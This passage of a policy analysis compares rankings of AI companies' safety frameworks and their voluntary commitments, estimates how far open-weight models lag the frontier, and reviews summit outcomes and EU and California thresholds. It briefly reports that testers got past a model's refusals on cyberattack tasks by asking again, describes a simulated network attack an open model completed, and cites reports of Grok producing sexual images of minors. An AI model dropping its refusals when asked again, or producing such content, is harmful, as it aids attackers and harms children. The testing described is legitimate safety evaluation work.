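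The method also scores companies more on whether they have a process than on how good it is. A company could score well for having a threshold even if that threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

Some of the scores are also out of date. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) appeared after all three reviews, so their findings on Naver describe the 2024 text. Stelling and colleagues scored the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, which the company replaced in 2026.

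### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute assessed behaviour as well as documents in its July 2026 index. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including test results, safety incidents, military work and answers to a survey. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. Mistral and Zhipu are the only smaller signatories in the index. The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, but also to represent each major region. These criteria left out Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic.

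| Area | Anthropic | xAI | Zhipu | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (4.3 is the maximum) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.65) | D- (0.88) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | F | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- |

Mistral came last of the nine. The experts found that it performed poorly on safety benchmarks and that its leaders consistently played down frontier risks. Mistral had complained that the institute penalises open-source work, but Zhipu, which also releases the weights of its flagship models, scored more than twice as high.

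Zhipu got a D- for safety frameworks although it had not published one. The experts gave it some credit for signing safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team, though one expert dismissed the commitments as "generic". Zhipu also answered the institute's survey, but Mistral did not. The index therefore partly rewards companies for supplying information, and the institute says it must assume their official reports are truthful.

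There were no fixed weights within each area, so two experts could emphasise different parts of the same evidence. DeepSeek scored 0.47, too close to Mistral's score for the gap to mean much. But Mistral failed five of the six areas and got a D- in the other, so its failing grade doesn't depend on one harsh judgement.

### An earlier set of promises

Some of the same companies had already made voluntary commitments to the American government. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied sixteen companies that signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met.

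The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while IBM scored 53%, Cohere 43% and Inflection 37%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023.

The two patterns are nearly the same, because six of the seven July signatories were Forum members by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the September average. Signing early doesn't seem to have helped a company that lacked the Forum members' other advantages.

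The scores for smaller companies are also a little generous. Four of the 30 indicators concern labels for AI-generated sound and images, and Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies whose models generate neither. Cohere, which sells language models, probably got four of its thirteen points this way. Cohere, IBM and Inflection scored zero on protecting model weights, but so did Meta and Nvidia. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero.

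On one indicator, Inflection and Google were the only companies to show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority, for example by making safety checks part of the pre-launch process.

Even with yes-or-no questions, the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

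The White House commitments dealt better than the Seoul commitments with companies behind the frontier. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than the best then available in the industry. When Cohere, IBM and others joined in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, so a company behind the frontier could no longer argue that its next model was exempt. The Seoul commitments, written eight months later, again used the industry's frontier as the threshold.

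### Why the rankings disagree

| Company | Elements found, of nine | Detailed score for the framework | 2026 index | White House promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 2.28 | 83% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 2.01 | 77% |
| Meta | 8 | 21% | 1.32 | 67% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not covered | Not covered |
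| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI | 5 | 16% | 0.65 | Not covered |
| Nvidia | 3 | 16% | Not covered | 50% |
| Cohere | 3 | 8% | Not covered | 43% |
| IBM | Not counted | Not covered | Not covered | 53% |
| Inflection | No framework | Not covered | Not covered | 37% |
| Zhipu | No framework | Not covered | 0.88 | Not covered |
| Mistral | No framework | Not covered | 0.33 | Not covered |

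METR and Stelling et al. ranked the four smaller companies in the same order: G42, Magic, Naver, Cohere. This agreement is some evidence that the ranking is sound, although both reviews are based on similar ideas about what a framework should contain.

METR counted seven elements in Magic's framework and three in Nvidia's, but Stelling and colleagues scored Nvidia higher, at 16% to Magic's 11%. METR gave Magic credit for naming an element, while Stelling and colleagues wanted detail, much of which Magic had put off writing. METR's count is the fairer measure of what Magic intended, but Stelling and colleagues' score is better for predicting what Magic would do with a dangerous model.

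The Future of Life Institute's experts graded companies on their conduct as well as their frameworks, which is why xAI finished below Zhipu overall even though xAI has a published framework and Zhipu does not. They graded xAI slightly higher on frameworks but failed it on current harms, citing reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors.

IBM outscored Cohere on the White House commitments, where it could earn points for reporting a model's limits and supporting education, but only Cohere has a framework that METR counts. These results are compatible because the White House and Seoul commitments asked for different things.

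The study by Stelling and colleagues rates Google DeepMind and Meta almost equally, but the index rates them very differently. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes more explicitly how a catastrophe could happen, while Google's leaves more to discretion. Other reviewers also count safety research and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. Among the smaller companies, Naver or Cohere might also do better in a review that counted their red-teaming and product safety. G42 might do worse if reviewers checked whether its promised audits had taken place.

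### Company size, outside help or distance from the frontier

A company's size explains very little about how its framework scored or whether it has one. Magic, a small start-up, scored about the same as Naver, which runs a national search engine, and slightly higher than Cohere. IBM and Samsung are larger than all three and have no framework for severe risks.

A company's distance from the frontier explains whether it published a framework much better than it explains the framework's quality. Every signatory with models close to the best published one, compared with four of the twelve smaller signatories. But xAI was close to the frontier and its framework had five of METR's elements, while G42 was far behind and its framework had nine.

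Outside help is the explanation that best fits the scores. The Frontier Model Forum consulted its members and published technical reports on how to write and apply frameworks. In METR's comparison, all six companies that belonged to the Forum in 2024 had frameworks with at least eight elements, and G42 was the only other company that did. The six averaged 24% in the study by Stelling and colleagues, while the other six companies averaged 14%, or 12% without G42. But the Forum's members are also rich, experienced and mostly at the frontier, so it is impossible to tell from their results how much the help contributed.

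G42 is the more useful case because it was outside the Forum and behind the frontier, yet scored exactly the members' average. But people from its two advisers, METR and SaferAI, also wrote these reviews. Advisers tend to recommend what they would look for as reviewers, so some of G42's lead probably reflects how well its text matched the reviewers' checklist.

Outside help was not enough by itself to earn a high score. Researchers at two outside organisations read Cohere's framework before publication, and it still came last. Its low scores come partly from Cohere's decision not to set catastrophic-risk thresholds, which both reviews treat as essential. G42 wanted to write the kind of framework its advisers recommended. Cohere's readers could have improved its framework's wording, but they could not have raised its score much unless Cohere had changed its mind about thresholds.

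## Whether companies far behind the frontier should be asked to sign

Eight of the twelve smaller signatories published no framework for severe risks, so the governments might have done better to ask fewer companies. Before the Paris summit, however, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that more companies sign, especially large Chinese ones such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance. After the summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* for safety work with "a tighter focus on the most advanced models". He was writing about international cooperation in general, not the Seoul commitments, but his advice suggests keeping the list of signatories short.

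Much depends on how long a company behind the frontier stays behind.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index.

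The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October. FutureSearch reports that CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

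| Source | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days (64 when its weights came out) |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average of the best open models | General | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
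| CAISI, via FutureSearch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own evaluations | 8 months |

Some of the spread comes from the methods. Raschka counts only public models, so the gap to the leading companies' internal models is probably larger. AISI didn't tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. *How far behind are open models?* dates each gap to the day an open model closes it, so Kimi K2.5 appears ten months behind in one comparison even though the model itself trailed by less.

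These figures describe the most capable companies behind the frontier, and the makers of Kimi and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments. Zhipu did, and it made both GLM models in the table. When AISI ran its tests, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute are probably much further behind.

### The case for asking many companies

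AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had measured. If the lag held, open-weight equivalents would arrive between August and November. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. But GLM-5.2 had already got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder.

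Safeguards barely got in the testers' way. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

AISI doesn't discuss who should have signed in Seoul, so using its results to argue for broad membership is an inference, though a strong one for Zhipu. If the governments had invited only the companies leading in May 2024, they would have had no promise from Zhipu, which later made this model. But despite its promise, Zhipu has not published a framework.

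A second argument, also inferred from the cases, is that planning early is cheaper. G42 gave itself about a year to put its safeguards in place, and the Seoul signatories had almost nine months just to publish a document. Both periods are longer than most of the lags in the table, so a company that starts planning when a leading company announces a dangerous ability may finish its own version of the model before its safeguards. Waiting for the safeguards would then mean holding back a product it has already paid for. This is a good reason to ask companies within a year or so of the frontier to sign, but it applies poorly to a company whose models fit on a laptop, unless that company is growing quickly.

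The Frontier Model Forum makes a different argument, that companies should implement their frameworks in similar ways so that outsiders can compare what they promise about their most advanced models. Such comparisons can include only companies that have a framework.

Dennis and colleagues' case is mainly diplomatic. They argue that China does not regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to negotiate about AI, but considers itself a founding member of the summit series. Chinese companies that sign a summit pledge are accepting rules their government had some part in making. The same reasoning applies to countries that want to depend less on American suppliers. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Mistral's Arthur Mensch said every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" (Nolan 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi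 Declaration*). Governments that agree with Mensch will keep supporting their own developers, which a pledge limited to the American leaders would not cover.

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, but none has published a framework so far. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge seven months after Seoul, though it is hard to know whether Seoul influenced it.

Broad membership might also weaken the leaders' main excuse, which is that their competitors have not bound themselves. This too is an inference, and it depends on which competitors sign. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause partly because its competitors had not made one, but its policy refers to "relevant" developers, and a framework from Naver would hardly have changed its decision. Public thresholds from Zhipu might have helped. A company that signs and then does nothing probably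 makes things worse, because it gives the leaders evidence that others don't keep such promises.

### The case for asking few

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. They were writing about voluntary pledges of every kind, but the danger is greater for a company far behind the frontier, because its framework can go unused for years, as Magic's may have.

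The frameworks' benefit is unproven, because nobody has published a check of whether the four smaller companies did what they wrote. The frameworks may still have been useful, since G42's security levels, for example, may have changed how it protects its model weights.

The worry about dilution is an inference from the cases, but the Frontier Model Forum provides a good example. It writes that twelve published frameworks demonstrate a "growing industry consensus on responsible development practices". They include Naver's framework, which never had capability thresholds, and that of Cohere, which argues against setting them for catastrophic risks. METR found thresholds in only nine. The Forum does add that companies vary significantly in how they implement their frameworks, but a minister who remembers only the number twelve will think the industry agrees on more than it does. Counting Samsung's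 five pages on phones and appliances would make the total even weaker evidence of consensus. One remedy is to shorten the list of signatories, but it would be easier to count only documents that contain a threshold and a halting condition.

Legislators have taken the burden on small companies seriously. According to a California Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue test to the state's AI bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have made a similar case in Brussels for their own companies.

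Full testing would be a heavy burden for a company like Magic, but the Seoul text did not require much of it from a developer of harmless models. Writing a page that names a limit and gives the current score takes little work. A stronger objection is that some duties don't fit some companies at all. Wang and colleagues note that the White House asked companies that mostly don't develop models to improve the security of their model weights. They recommend tailoring commitments to individual companies or to a layer of the industry. Samsung, for example, might have responded well to a question about models on phones.

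The last objection is that when some companies break their promises, others become less likely to keep theirs. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project said governments and civil society must make sure companies don't benefit reputationally from safety promises they fail to keep. The further claim that one company's failure encourages others is an inference, and the record is ambiguous. No signatory that had missed the deadline published a framework between March and December 2025, as one would expect if missing it had no consequences. But none of the twelve companies with frameworks withdrew theirs. When the leading companies weakened their policies, they cited competition at the frontier, not the lack of a framework at Inflection or 01.AI.

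### What the Paris and New Delhi summits did with the promise

Publicity was the only penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments, and the summits were the obvious place to apply it. Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits to become the definitive global forum for tracking the commitments, with companies reporting to the other participants. Companies had already given detailed updates on their frameworks at a conference held by AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI in November 2024.

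The French organisers had other priorities. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the official programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city. The summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists science, policy standards, and solutions with a focus on open AI models as its main principles. The United States and Britain, which had obtained the companies' promise, refused to sign the statement.

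Companies therefore got little credit in Paris for good frameworks, and those without a good one did not have to explain themselves on the main stage. That suited Mistral, whose home country's president was the host. MLex accurately described the responses to earlier international commitments as patchy, but this did not put pressure on any particular company.

Some critics faulted the pledges for being voluntary. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued in Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that the summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul commitments into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called for an end to non-binding commitments. If they are right, how many companies sign matters much less than whether anyone can enforce the commitments.

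The next summit, in New Delhi, produced commitments on a different subject. On 19 February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, in which companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI and to test it better in under-represented languages and cultures. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. None of these companies is one of the smaller Seoul signatories.

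This pledge brought in small companies from a new country, as supporters of broad membership had wanted, but neither promise concerns severe risks. A developer can keep both without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, calls the new commitments a retreat from Seoul and notes that several signatories had still not published the frameworks they had promised. The governments' declaration, which 88 countries and organisations adopted, does not mention frontier AI.

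Reactions differed. Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security more urgently than ever, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) argues that America's endorsement of the declaration suggests it may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The next summit will be in Switzerland.

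### Whom the laws cover

Legislators have had to decide which companies their AI laws cover. The European Union uses computing power, and *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 uses both computing power and revenue. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

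A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. This is close to what the Seoul signatories promised, but it is legally binding. A frontier developer with less revenue has lighter duties. For example, it must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering things like the model's intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

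As the bill advanced, its revenue threshold rose from the committee's first figure of $100 million to $500 million, exempting more companies. A later California Assembly analysis lists the increase among several changes made to answer opponents, along with the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Suppose a company rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the limit of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million, and reaching 10²⁶ would cost roughly $140 million. On the same assumptions, Magic's $4 million training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, under a third of the European limit.

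Active parameters and training tokens give estimates of training compute for some of the other companies' models, as they did for Mistral Large 4. Cohere would have needed about 67 trillion tokens to take Command A+ to 10²⁵ operations, twice as many as Mistral, and probably used fewer. The largest Falcon 3 model would have needed about 170 trillion. Mistral's chips would have had to run for two months at about twice their rated speed for 16-bit training to take Large 4 to California's limit.

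| Smaller signatory | Above the EU's 10²⁵ operations? | Subject to California's framework duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably, because of Large 4 | No, too little compute |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Possibly, given the strength of their models | Probably not, too little compute |
| Magic | Probably not yet | No, too little compute |
| Cohere | Probably not | Probably not, too little compute |
| Naver, IBM, Samsung | Unclear | Enough revenue, but no sign of a model near 10²⁶ |
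| G42 | Unclear | No sign of a model near 10²⁶ |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Not with Falcon 3 | No, too little compute |
| 01.AI, Inflection | Unlikely, since both have changed their business | Unlikely |

California's framework duty therefore probably applies to none of the twelve, and only one or two are clearly at risk of falling under the EU's rules. Both legislatures targeted a much narrower group of companies than the governments did in Seoul.

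Compute is easy to measure in advance, but it is becoming a worse indicator of danger, because models well behind the frontier can exceed a limit and capable ones can fall below it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's limit, many of them presumably well behind the frontier. Experts including Yoshua Bengio support revising the limit, but the Commission had not committed to doing so at the time. If the Commission raised it to California's level, Large 4 would fall below it. A smaller Magic run, which cost about $500,000, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. Any limit between the amounts of compute used for those two models would cover DeepSeek's but miss Magic's, which was about as good. The EU can partly address this, since the Commission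 can also designate a model below the limit on other grounds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that in California a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

California's revenue test protects start-ups, as intended, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A small company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and then released its weights would have to publish a transparency report, but not a framework. Few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can spend $140 million on one training run, so the exemption applies to few developers in practice, though it will matter more as chips get cheaper.

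The EU's rules are also enforceable, unlike the Seoul commitments. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission can now run its own evaluations, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order a model's withdrawal, though that would do little about an open-weight model. It prefers to begin with technical discussions.

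### Lighter duties, shared testing and invitations

One compromise is to ask many companies to sign but to let their duties grow as their models become more capable. METR's template for developers behind the frontier works this way, and California's two tiers are a cruder version. At a minimum, each company would publish a limit on a few tests, its latest scores, and what it will do when a model passes the limit, which would address most of the complaint about cost. The weak point is the start of the heavier duties, because outsiders may not know when a company has reached its limit. Magic, for example, has not disclosed its coding score. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it. A yearly report of this kind, with scores, would let outsiders see whether a company had reached its own limit.

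Government institutes could also do some of the testing. AISI measured GLM-5.2 without relying on a framework from Zhipu, and a start-up that can't afford a biology or cyber team could use the government's. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants the British and American institutes to help companies test models before release, and later to bring in allied countries. A network of institutes already existed, with ten founding members. Seven of the twelve smaller signatories come from member countries: Naver, Samsung, Cohere, Mistral, Magic, IBM and Inflection. The other five come from China and the United Arab Emirates, which aren't members. They include Zhipu, whose models most need testing.

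Timing is a bigger difficulty. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after its developer had published the weights. Testing then is still valuable because it warns defenders, but it can't change the decision to release. To test a model before release, an institute needs the developer's cooperation, so it still needs some promise from the developer. For an open-weight company, a promise to give a government institute early access may be more valuable than a long document.

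The narrowest compromise is to invite a company only once its model passes a threshold. This extends Wang and colleagues' advice on targeting, and the EU's duty to notify is a compulsory version of the same approach. An invitation would mean more if fewer companies received one, and nobody would have to treat a phone model as a catastrophic risk. But governments would need to know which models had passed, and a company that had just caught up would have a strong reason to decline. With a lag of three to eight months, it would also have little time to prepare. The threshold would have to be low enough to give a company about a year's warning, which is what G42 allowed itself. That threshold would probably still include Zhipu and Mistral, and leave out Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute until their models improved.
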